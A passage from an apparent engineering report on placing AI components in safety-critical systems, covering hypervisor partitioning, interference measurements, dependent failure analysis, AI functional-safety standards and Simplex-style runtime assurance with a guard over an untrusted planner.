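Manufacturers can keep Linux and the GPU driver at QM by running them on a hypervisor, a small program that divides the chip among several operating systems. Linux, the GPU driver and the network run in one QM partition, and the guard runs in another with its own simple operating system. The hypervisor and the guard's operating system need ASIL D. The hypervisor must also control the IOMMU, because a QM driver that could change the IOMMU's settings could give the GPU access to the guard's memory.

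Jailhouse, the hypervisor that Yen and colleagues use, takes control only after Linux has booted, so QM software briefly controls the entire machine during start-up. A safety argument for such a design has to show either that Linux cannot leave behind settings that weaken the partitions or that the hypervisor checks those settings.

A manufacturer can buy a hypervisor already developed to ASIL D as what ISO 26262 calls a safety element out of context. The supplier did not know which car it would go into, so the safety manual lists assumptions about its use. ZVEI warns that the rating is valid only if the final system satisfies these assumptions. For example, a hypervisor could be rated ASIL D for separating memory while its manual leaves the buyer to manage memory traffic.

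Developers can also write the inference code, which runs the network, as what ZVEI calls "silent software". Such code has no safety function, but its developers show that it does not interfere with other software's memory, for example by checking every array index and pointer. "Implicitly safe" software also has dedicated timing properties. The network's weights would still have no ASIL, but this is a realistic goal for the inference code because it performs the same kinds of operation whatever the weights are.

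### How much a neighbour can slow the guard

Partitions protect memory contents better than they protect timing. *SP-IMPact* (2025), a paper on hypervisors that assign fixed resources to each partition, explains that the partitions still compete for the last-level cache, main memory and the system bus. The guard may wait a long time for its data even if it has its own core.

Yen and colleagues measured the benefit of partitioning on a robot arm whose controller runs 1,000 cycles a second. Their chip has four Arm application cores and a separate real-time core. They recorded the control traffic for ten minutes under a normal mixed workload, then replayed the workload with partitions. Partitioning reduced the standard deviation of the cycle time from 12.58 to 1.95 microseconds and the largest deviation from 321.5 to 32.8 microseconds. The controller missed no cycles in either recording, so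 the experiment shows that partitioning made timing steadier, but not that it prevented missed deadlines. Ten minutes of one workload is also not enough to establish a worst case.

Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *H-MBR*, ran two virtual machines on a four-core Arm board under the Bao hypervisor. One used a single core to run automotive benchmarks on Linux, while the other used three cores to write to memory continuously. The second machine slowed one memory-intensive benchmark by up to 2.3 times, even though each machine had its own cores.

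Their remedy is to give the neighbour a budget of memory accesses for each short period. A counter in each core raises an interrupt when the budget runs out, and the hypervisor then idles the core until the next period. With strict budgets, the slowdown disappeared. The timer that starts each period slowed the neighbour by 14.3% when the period was 1 microsecond, 2% at 2 microseconds and less than 1% at 10 microseconds. A strict budget also slows the neighbour because its cores spend time idle. The counters are inside the processor cores, so they can limit memory accesses by the planner's ordinary code but not by its GPU.

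*AXI-REALM* regulates accelerators as well, using extra hardware where each unit connects to the bus. A typical bus gives every unit a turn, but turns can differ greatly in length, so a core requesting one word can wait behind an accelerator's entire 256-word burst. In the paper's test on Carfield, an open-source chip design, a core copied a kilobyte of data while an accelerator used the same on-chip memory. Each access by the core took 266 cycles instead of 11, and the copy ran at 1% of its normal speed. Splitting the accelerator's bursts into single words brought the access time back to 11 cycles and the copy to 68% of normal speed. The copy reached about 95% when the hardware also gave the core a larger share of the traffic. The added units occupy about 1.6% of the chip area.

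The researchers repeated the test with a machine learning application on the accelerators. The application made a program that controls a car window up to 9.7 times slower, and regulation restored up to 99% of the program's normal speed. A lift control program did not slow down, because it mostly computes and rarely waits for shared memory. A guard that fits in memory private to its core should be similarly hard to disturb. Regulating the bus does not solve contention in a shared cache. When the core and the accelerator both used external memory through a shared cache, the core ran at only 23% of its normal speed with regulation and 4% without it.

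Manufacturers that buy finished chips cannot add such hardware. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studied the NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor and GPU share one memory. The processor ran four tasks typical of robots, including obstacle mapping and distance estimation from two cameras, while a language model generated text on the GPU. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the model did not slow them.

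The difference in memory traffic explains much of this. A language model with eight billion parameters reads about 15 gigabytes for each token (a word or part of one), while a typical robot task moves at most 1.6 gigabytes per cycle. The DGX Spark has no counters for memory traffic and no way to limit it directly. Restricting the model to 8 of the GPU's 48 computing units barely helped. With the GPU set to pause whenever a robot task was active, the worst task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines, because the pause took effect only after the current pass through the network. A pass took about 70 milliseconds for a token and 285 for an image, while the robot tasks had 45 to 70 milliseconds to finish.

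Ripple, Zhang and Ma's own scheduler, divides each pass into layers and releases work only when the robot tasks have time to spare. It kept each task's late results below the 2% limit they had set. That limit may suit robot tasks that can tolerate an occasional late result, but under it a guard that checks ten proposals a second could be late 720 times an hour. Ripple would also be the separating mechanism, so it would need the guard's integrity level. The prototype has about 16,000 lines of Python.

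The DGX Spark is a desktop machine, but NVIDIA's Jetson Thor module for robots has the same amount of shared memory and the same peak bandwidth. The tests on these platforms use different workloads, so their slowdowns are not directly comparable. None of the tests gives an upper limit on the slowdown in a particular car. Engineers have to find that limit on the car's own chip.

### What aviation authorities ask for

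Aviation authorities have dealt with much the same problem on multi-core processors. The US advisory circular, FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), defines an interference channel as a property of the platform that may cause interference between software applications or tasks. The applicant has to identify these channels, verify the chosen protection against each one, and show that total demand does not exceed the chip's resources when all the software is running. The applicant has to treat any channel discovered late in the project the same way. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) is the European counterpart.

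The amount of testing depends on the partitioning. A platform has robust time partitioning if no partition exceeds its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. If the platform protects memory and other resources as robustly, applicants may test each application and measure its worst-case running time separately. Otherwise, they have to test any software still open to interference on the real chip, with all the other software running in the final configuration. The FAA considers simulation less likely than testing on the chip to reveal errors, because the interference happens inside proprietary mechanisms.

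The circular makes an exception that could matter for AI accelerators. Its objectives do not apply to cores that communicate only over conventional aircraft databuses, a category that includes graphics processors controlled by another core. The exception does not cover cores that share memory, cache or the chip's internal interconnect. The most natural reading is that a GPU sharing main memory with the guard gets no exemption, and the DGX Spark measurements support that reading. The wording leaves some room for argument, so an applicant would benefit from settling the point with the regulator early.

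### Dependent failure analysis on one chip

Interference is only part of the problem, because a shared cause can also disable the planner and the guard together. Dependent failure analysis looks for both. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not simply the product of their separate probabilities. For independent failures A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

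Suppose one in 1,000 of the planner's proposals is unsafe, and the guard finishes one in 1,000 checks late. If these events are independent, they coincide once in a million checks. But crowded streets might cause both, if more objects in view make the planner's task harder and increase its memory traffic. The two could then coincide nearly once in 1,000 checks.

The analysis begins with a list of the pairs of elements that must not fail together or make each other fail. In the car, these include the planner and the guard, the guard and its watchdog, and the guard and the fallback. For each pair, engineers look for coupling factors, which *ISO 26262 Dependent Failure Analysis Using PSS* defines as shared characteristics or relationships that make the elements' failures dependent. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source automotive software project, includes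 the operating system and its scheduler, libraries, the communication stack, configuration data, execution time and allocated memory. Engineers then identify events that could act through each factor, trace their effects on both elements, choose a measure against them and test it.

Suppose the planner and guard run on one chip and share memory, a clock, a power supply and an accelerator. The planner could corrupt the guard's data in shared memory or delay its accesses, so the design needs an MPU, an IOMMU and a limit on memory traffic. A hardware fault in the memory could also affect both at once. Engineers can test the response by injecting memory errors that error correction cannot repair, or by forcing faults in address translation, and checking that the car still stops safely.

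A shared clock can slow the guard without interrupting it. On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX, a computer module for robots, all four cores in a group run at the same clock frequency. *HiDVFS* (2026) reports a test in which a top-priority task had to complete about 10.1 milliseconds of work every 50 milliseconds while another workload kept the chip busy. With the two in separate groups, the task averaged 10.09 to 10.11 milliseconds and missed none of its 200 deadlines, whatever the other group's clock speed. The paper concludes that protection depends on reserving a group and not on priority alone. The test lasted only about ten seconds, but it is a reason to give the guard in the car its own core group and fix that group's clock frequency. The watchdog also needs a separate clock. Otherwise, a clock failure that stops the guard will also stop the timer meant to detect it.

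The power supply needs a similar safeguard outside the chip. If the voltage drops and the chip resets, nothing running on it can start the fallback, so a separate device with its own supply has to detect that the chip has stopped sending signals and stop the car. Favaro and Piovesan's gate array was separate in this way. The FAA likewise suggests that applicants consider a "safety net" that is independent of the processor and works whatever causes the misbehaviour.

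The simplest way to prevent interference on the accelerator is to keep the guard off it. If the guard needs the accelerator, for example to process camera images, assigning the guard and the planner to different computing units does not fully separate them. According to *PairSight* (2026), two networks on separate units of a GPU still share its second-level cache, memory channels and interconnect. Operations that use a lot of memory slowed down most, and the slowdown of one operation ranged from negligible to more than twofold, depending on what ran beside it. A test with one neighbouring network is therefore weak evidence of the delay that another would cause.

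Safety processors often use two cores in lockstep. Both run the same instructions, and a circuit compares the results, so a random fault in one core shows up as a mismatch. Lockstep does not protect against every fault. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety-Critical IP and SoCs* notes that a systematic error can affect both cores, and that a fault in the shared clock network can affect both a function and its safety mechanism.

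The analysis may lead the team to move the guard to a separate microcontroller, which removes most of these couplings but adds another part and a communication link. If the guard stays on the chip, the argument depends on the list of couplings being complete. Fault injection can show that a measure works against a known coupling, but it cannot find couplings missing from the list. *SP-IMPact* notes that existing static analysis methods often concentrate on one shared resource, such as the last-level cache, and overlook others, such as IOMMUs and interrupt controllers. Ladkin's question about how anyone knows that the analysis was done well also applies here, and the answer still relies heavily on the engineers' experience.

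### Separation does not make the output correct

Interference can make a component miss its deadline without changing its outputs. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran the same image-recognition network on the GPU and the CPU of a small NVIDIA computer. The GPU version took about 11 milliseconds per image with or without heavy load. Under load, the CPU version's average time rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, exceeding the 100 milliseconds available in each cycle. Its outputs were identical to those without load, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the delay.

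Swami measured whether load changed the network's outputs, not whether the outputs were correct, so a network that misidentified an image the same way every time would have passed. The test images did not match the network's full set of categories closely enough to score its accuracy.

The same limit applies to the planner. With a memory protection unit, a traffic budget, a separate clock and a complete dependent failure analysis, the manufacturer can show that the planner cannot corrupt or delay the guard, but not that the planner has detected a person in the road.

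## How standards written for AI place learned components in safety systems

The separation rules apply to all software, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it. Since 2024, standards bodies have also published documents specifically about AI in safety systems. The most general is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It is a technical report (TR), so it provides information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

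When TR 5469 was written, mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. TR 5469 presents, as an example, a classification scheme with one scale for the technology and another for how a system uses it.

### Technology classes and usage levels

An AI technology's class depends on how far existing safety methods can cover it. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of what safety requires, but developers can identify further methods, such as additional verification, to cover the rest. For class III, the standards are insufficient and nobody knows which further methods would reduce the risk enough.

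A single component can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be class I because engineers can review them like other software, but the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. In the car, the planner's inference code could therefore be class I while its weights are not.

The class depends on the state of knowledge as well as on the network. The report limits its statement about class III to what was known at the time of publication. A person detector that was class III in 2024 could become class II, with no change to its weights, if researchers found a convincing way to verify it.

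The usage level depends on how close the AI is to the safety function. The table combines the two scales and adds examples from the car.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the car | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system; can make automated decisions | Planner's network also tells the guard how far away the nearest obstacle is | Existing standards | Further requirements | No known route |
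| A2 | In the safety system; cannot make automated decisions | Network reports a dirty camera lens | Existing standards | Further requirements | No known route |
| B1 | Development only; the resulting function can decide automatically | AI tool drafts code for the guard | Existing standards | Further requirements | No known route |
| B2 | Development only; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | AI tool drafts code for a diagnostic display | Existing standards | Further requirements | No known route |
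| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Planner proposes paths; the guard checks them with its own sensors | Existing standards | Further requirements | No known route |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Planner runs in a partition and only records its proposals while a person drives | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

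Rows A1, C and D contain three variants of the car. All three could use the same planner network if it always computes both a path and the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the A1 variant, the guard relies on that distance, while in the C variant, the guard ignores the distance and checks the path with its own sensors. In the D variant, often called shadow mode, the planner has no effect on the car's motion, and engineers compare its recorded proposals with what the driver did.

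The levels also restrict when the AI may learn. At levels A1 to C it may learn only during development, while at level D it may continue to learn in use. A planner that adjusted its weights as the car drove would therefore have to be at level D.

The assessment of a diagnostic function can depend on its role. If the guard has its own way of detecting a blocked camera, a network's failure to detect a dirty lens matters little. If the guard uses the image unless the network reports a fault, the same failure could leave a pedestrian undetected.

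Neither the class nor the level depends on the SIL. A class II network at level A1 falls in the same cell whether the safety function is SIL 1 or SIL 3, although the permitted failure rates for the two can differ a hundredfold. Developers have to work out separately how much evidence each SIL requires.

### A guarded planner at level C or level D

TR 5469 requires two things of AI at level D: it must be separated from the safety function, for example by a sandbox or a hypervisor, and it must have no impact on that function. Many manufacturers would like to place a guarded planner at this level, and the planner in the car already runs in its own partition. But TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which a guarded planner may also do.

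A planner depends on the guard whenever it proposes an unsafe path. Suppose the guard wrongly approves one unsafe proposal in 10,000. If the planner makes an unsafe proposal every 100 hours, one gets through about once in a million hours of driving. If a new version makes one every hour, one gets through about once in 10,000 hours. The risk is a hundred times higher, even though the guard has not changed and the partition has worked perfectly.

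Level C is a better fit than level D for a planner whose proposals move the car, however strong its partition is, because a worse planner creates more situations that a working guard misjudges. Supporters of level D could reply that engineers can rate the guard for continuous demand, as if every proposal were unsafe. A guard that stops working then counts as a dangerous failure immediately, so a worse planner cannot raise the calculated failure rate. This reply covers hardware faults that disable the guard, but not misjudgments by a working guard.

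The choice of level matters greatly for a class III planner, because existing safety concepts are enough at level D but the table lists no known route at level C. Level D depends on "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", which leaves some room for argument because a manufacturer could present the guard's limits as behaviour control. An assessor who accepts this should at least ask for evidence of how often the guard has to intervene.

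### How a class II component earns its place

For class II, TR 5469 divides the making of a learned component into three stages. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists them as data acquisition, knowledge induction (training), and the processing and generation of outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties that matter for safety, break each one into specific questions, select methods to answer them and set acceptance criteria.

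Verifiability, one of the properties, raises questions such as how to assess the performance of a network that detects people for the guard and how to decide that verification is complete. The developers first have to define a correct output and the range of inputs they will test, then choose a performance measure. Egawa and Mariani list measures for pixels, whole images, sequences of images and entire datasets, and the choice can affect whether the network is judged acceptable. A network that misses a person in one image but detects them in the next may be acceptable, while a network with the same miss rate that misses one person for twenty images in a row may not be. A measure that averages over single images does not distinguish between these two networks.

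This procedure gives developers an orderly way to build an argument, but it does not set acceptance thresholds. Its result depends on whether the developers chose the right properties, and for a planner in city traffic they may be unable to show that they did.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI. The third edition will permit some AI, depending on its technology class. In February 2025, IEC circulated a draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements. The draft's scope covers class I software directly and class II software in combination with additional requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III.

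Falling within the scope matters because the draft lets developers consider a safety function's target failure rate achieved if they meet all the requirements. They could make that claim for a function with a class II network if they also met the requirements of TS 22440. The draft gives no requirements to meet for a function that relies on a class III network.

The draft's omission of class III does not ban class III networks from the machine. On the most natural reading, a class III planner outside the safety function is still subject to the ordinary rule on independence. The draft's scope clause mentions technology classes but not usage levels, so the distinction between usage levels C and D does not directly affect the scope.

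A note in the draft adds that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A SIL on an AI computer is therefore not a rating of the AI, and a chip could have evidence suitable for a SIL 3 function while running a planner that has none. The chip's evidence would cover hardware faults, such as a memory error that flips a bit in one of the planner's weights, but not a weight that was set badly in training, because the chip would store and multiply that weight correctly.

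The draft of Part 3, on software, which IEC (2025) published for comment, does not match Part 1. Its scope clause covers class I and, in a second item, "class II and III", both without conditions. Taken literally, this would extend the software requirements to class III, which Part 1 leaves out. The draft's foreword limits its AI content to references to external guidance, and notes to the scope clause refer readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440. The most likely explanation is an editing error in the second item. The two drafts also disagree on where the classes are defined. Part 1 refers to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of IEC's draft of Part 4, but 3.2.17 in that draft defines a way of verifying software tools.

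Voting on the final drafts of the new edition had closed by 13 November 2026, but IEC still had Part 1 in development in the middle of that month. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, but its timetable may be unreliable because it also places the 2025 committee vote in early 2026. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one appears.

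The final wording on AI may differ from the draft. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 still includes a clarification of the scope for AI by technology class, but it does not reproduce the clause. IEC's summary of Part 3 has no entry on AI, but it lists new requirements for offline support tools and regression testing (repeating tests after a change), which could affect AI that helps to write the guard's code, at levels B1 and B2. Anyone who plans to use the class II route should check the published scope clauses before relying on the 2025 text.

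### TS 22440

The class II route also depends on TS 22440. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but it needs less agreement among national bodies than an international standard. The TS 22440 series has the same general title as TR 5469 and covers the same three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a development tool.

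Part 1 contains the requirements. According to its abstract, developers should use it together with the applicable functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. The German standards body, DIN, plans to adopt Part 1 and began its project, *Artificial intelligence*, in February 2025. Part 2 gives guidance. Part 3, listed in catalogues as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, with at least one more vote to come.

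The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer developers of class II components to unpublished requirements if it appears before Part 1 of TS 22440. Developers could work from TR 5469 in the meantime, but it describes methods without saying which ones are enough.

### Road vehicles, rail and aviation

For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems, and ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, to cover their functional insufficiencies. It is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. For example, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, although ISO 21448 does not.

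These standards describe how to build an assurance argument for each project, with evidence from data, testing and operation. They do not set detailed requirements for every use of AI, on the grounds that the uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 relates its guidance to the classes and levels of TR 5469, which the standard itself does not use. The guidance corresponds to usage levels A1, A2 and C, and a case where ISO 26262 is sufficient corresponds to class I. A manufacturer applies the guidance if the AI has a safety requirement, for example if it is a network that gives the guard its obstacle distance. The QM planner in the car has no safety requirement, so the guidance does not apply to it, even though its unsafe proposals place demands on the guard.

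That result holds only if the safety argument assumes nothing about the planner. Suppose the manufacturer calculates the car's risk assuming that the planner makes at most one unsafe proposal in 100 hours. That limit is then effectively a safety requirement, even if nobody has written it down as one, and the planner should be within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. An assessor can look for such hidden requirements by asking which numbers in the risk calculation would change if the planner became worse.

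The rail sector has been more cautious. EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning in its table of software architecture techniques. In April 2026 CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, published a draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), with a comment deadline of 26 June. It adds no technical requirements because its committee considered standards for verifying AI too immature to justify loosening the existing provisions.

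The amendment's guidance describes four problems with machine learning that the committee is not confident existing techniques, or those under development, can solve. Developers have to show that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify software whose structure they cannot analyse, confirm that the network learned the intended function, and deal with adversarial attacks and the network's lack of causal understanding. In the terms of TR 5469, this comes close to treating learned safety functions as class III. Under the guidance, the code that defines and trains a model should also meet the standard's requirements if the model implements a function with a SIL.

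The committee is more open to AI as a development tool. The draft clarifies that the table covers the architecture of software that runs on the railway and does not apply directly to support tools or source code production. A developer could therefore use a language model to draft signalling code without conflicting with the table's entry on AI, if the code and the tool meet the rest of the standard. For cloud tools whose models change, the draft asks developers to consider recording the versions and keeping local copies so they can reproduce the results.

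SAE, an engineering standards body, is developing AS6983, a process standard for developing and certifying safety-related aeronautical products that use AI, jointly with working group 114 of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. Egawa and Mariani's 2022 overview lists both the standard and the working group. An applicant can rely on AS6983 only after the two bodies have published it and an aviation authority has accepted it. In November 2025, EASA, the European aviation regulator, opened a consultation on its own proposals for trustworthy AI. They centre on learning assurance, which is evidence about how developers selected data and trained and tested a model.

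### Who has to follow these documents

None of these documents is law on its own. A standard usually gains its force from a contract, a regulator's decision or a court that treats it as evidence of good practice. A car manufacturer can, for instance, require a supplier to follow ISO/PAS 8800 as a condition of purchase. IEC publishes its standards as recommendations for international use and leaves product certification to independent bodies. According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the software company Gofore, IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so complying with it does not create a legal presumption that a product is safe.

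The rail standard has the closest connection to legislation. CENELEC drew up the amendment under a request from the European Commission linked to the EU directive on rail interoperability. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that comply with it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Manufacturers may show compliance another way, but they then have to make the case themselves. The amendment's guidance on AI would remain informative even after adoption.

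TR 5469 is therefore not directly binding, but its classes will matter in practice if the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps them in its scope. An assessor will then have to decide whether a network is class II or class III to determine whether the standard covers it. The definitions depend on whether suitable methods exist, and experts disagree about that. One assessor might accept a person detector as class II for a warehouse with fixed lighting and a few types of clothing but not for a public street, while another might reject it for both.

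Assessors must also judge whether the separation is sufficient for level D and how much extra evidence a class II component needs at a given SIL. They can use the methods in Annex F and the interference tests to judge separation, but they have little established practice to follow in deciding how much extra evidence is needed. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 adds requirements on how independent the people who verify, validate and assess a system must be from its developers. This independence is especially important for these judgements because a developer whose product depends on a class II rating has an interest in the outcome.

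## First view: rest the safety claim on a guard and none of it on the AI

Assessors may not need to decide whether a planner is class II or class III if the safety argument doesn't rely on the planner. On this view, the manufacturer assumes that the planner could propose anything at any moment and shows that the guard and the fallback would still keep the car safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They start from airliners, where a catastrophic failure must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show such a low rate, but engineers can justify it because they understand the system almost completely, including its hazards, how the design removes them and why the code matches the design.

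Such understanding also makes testing more informative. With no other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n*. If engineers are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test lets them expect about 10*n* more hours without failure. A small first fleet that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year would then need 10,000 hours of testing, and evidence from that year would support running the fleet for a second.

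Developers of a neural network lack this starting confidence because they cannot explain its inner workings well enough to argue that it has few faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore trust simpler components that guard the network, arranged in layers so that one failure does not cause an accident. Carmakers already treat bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "dependability perspective" with a "trustworthiness perspective", which seeks assurance for the network itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Real designs lie between the two, depending on how much the safety case relies on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome more reliable networks, but they want a justified limit on how often a system fails, which a better test score does not provide. Their blunter position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems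 Engineering Approach* (2025), calls learned components "untrusted black boxes" and urges engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to design systems that use AI safely.

They also concede that a guard on a public road may need AI to perceive its surroundings, which weakens the argument. Their clearest example is a drone that must stay inside a fixed volume of airspace, since conventional navigation can give the guard the drone's position.

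### The Simplex architecture

The standard form of this design is the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and the guiding idea, "using simplicity to control complexity", to Sha in 2001. An untrusted controller does the normal work, a simple controller serves as the fallback, and a decision module uses a rule to switch between them. In the car, the planner is the untrusted controller, the controlled stop is the fallback, and the guard is the decision module.

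In each cycle, the guard predicts what the car's position and speed will be at the next check if it follows the planner's proposal. If the fallback could still bring the car to safety from there, the guard passes the proposal on. Otherwise, the guard hands control to the fallback and may return it to the planner once the car is well within its limits again.

The rule has to account for future states because a violation can become unavoidable before the machine has broken any limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine within those limits from that state onward. A car moving at 10 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres away is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one, since it cannot stop in time. The guard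 has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how far the state can change in one time step.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, test for recoverability by simulating the fallback on board. In simpler symbols than theirs, let L(x) be the margin by which state x satisfies the limits, negative if it breaks one. Let B(x) be zero or more in a small set of resting states where the fallback can hold the machine indefinitely. If x_t is the state after t seconds of fallback from x, then

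R(x) = min{ B(x_T), smallest L(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

When R(x) is zero or more, the fallback reaches a resting state within T seconds without breaking any limit on the way. For the car, L is the gap to the nearest obstacle minus the minimum distance, and the resting state is a standstill.

If the rule is too cautious, it stops the car unnecessarily, and if it is too lax, it misses the last chance to stop. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the hard part is working out which states the fallback can recover from.

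Engineers disagree about whether they have to verify the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires heavy verification of the fallback and another that assumes nothing about it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach and prove that runtime checks can replace advance proof of the fallback. In these designs, the guard checks each sequence of commands before accepting it and stores the last one that passed. If a later check fails or runs late, the machine follows the stored sequence. For the car, that would be a stop along a stretch of road that the guard has already found clear. The safety claim then depends on the checker and its predictions.

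### The latest moment to brake

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a man standing in its lane, and the guard has its own radar, which reports his distance correctly. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, about half of what a dry road allows, so the braking distance is

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

The car covers another 3 metres in the 0.3 seconds between the radar measurement and full braking. The guard checks ten times a second, so the car can travel 1 more metre between checks. With a minimum gap of 2 metres, the guard has to act when the man is 16 metres away. If the radar first detects him at 40 metres, the planner has 2.4 seconds to slow down or steer around him. After that, the guard brakes, whatever the planner proposes.

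| Speed | Braking rate | Braking distance | Delay and check interval (0.4 s) | Minimum gap | Guard must act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 4 m | 2 m | 16 m |
| 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² (slippery road) | 20 m | 4 m | 2 m | 26 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 8 m | 2 m | 50 m |

These distances assume a steady speed. If the car could be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes act, the first figure rises to nearly 18 metres. The assumed grip matters even more, because a guard that uses the 16-metre limit on the slippery road could let the car hit the man at about 6 metres per second.

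A man who steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead is already inside the limit, and the car would hit him at about 3 metres per second even if the guard braked at once. To prevent that, the guard has to hold the car to about 8 metres per second wherever it can see only 12 metres ahead. So besides braking in an emergency, the guard has to keep the car out of states in which braking could no longer prevent a collision.

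### What an assessor has to see

In ISO 26262 terms, this design matches the D(D) + QM(D) split, in which the guard carries the whole requirement. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that in aviation, likewise, the components that bound an untrusted function need the assurance level that the function would have needed, up to level A.

| What the manufacturer must show | Evidence in the car | Example of a failure |
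|---|---|---|
| The guard's rating covers the whole hazard | ASIL D evidence for the guard, the fallback and the data they rely on | Guard relies on a distance from a QM network |
| The planner has no other path to the actuators | Wiring and network diagrams; tests that send planner commands directly to each actuator | Steering unit accepts parking commands from the planner's computer |
| The fallback is always available | Separate power and control path; tests that start it after a crash in each operating mode | Operating system crash stops both guard and fallback |
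| The guard's limits are explicit | Speeds, road surfaces and sensor ranges it covers; a means of keeping the car within them | Car drives at 20 m/s with a radar range of 40 m |

Engineers can easily violate the second condition without noticing. The planner's computer may share a network with dozens of control units, and one of them might accept its commands for a convenience feature that nobody included in the safety analysis. An indirect path is just as dangerous, such as the planner being able to put the guard into maintenance mode. The simplest protection is to connect the actuators only to the guard's output. Where the actuators are on a shared network, they can reject any command that lacks a cryptographic code only the guard can produce.

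The fallback needs protection too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can break that guarantee. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves both to a separate programmable chip, much as Favaro and Piovesan did with their speed check.

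Assessors also need a way to look for gaps in the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory, divide the monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. They require engineers to list "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, and answer each one.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its main standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a function during design, including when the function uses machine learning.

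The standard puts two limits around the machine. Crossing the outer one means the safety system has failed, while crossing the inner one starts the recovery. For the car, the outer limit is the 2-metre gap and the inner one is the 16-metre trigger. The standard also defines coverage:

coverage = (conditions the monitors can judge) ∩ (conditions the recovery functions can handle)

If the car's radar works on ice but its controlled stop does not, icy roads are outside the coverage. The designer has to ensure the system operates only within the coverage, so the manufacturer must either develop a better stop or keep the car off icy roads. ASTM also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function, and asks designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

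Following F3269 does not by itself lead to certification. When ASTM wrote the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) still described the aim as developing the standard until the FAA would agree that monitors built to it were sufficient.

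Auto GCAS, which ASTM uses as an example, is the best-known system in service. It prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The untrusted controller in this case is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5 g climb and then returns control to the pilot.

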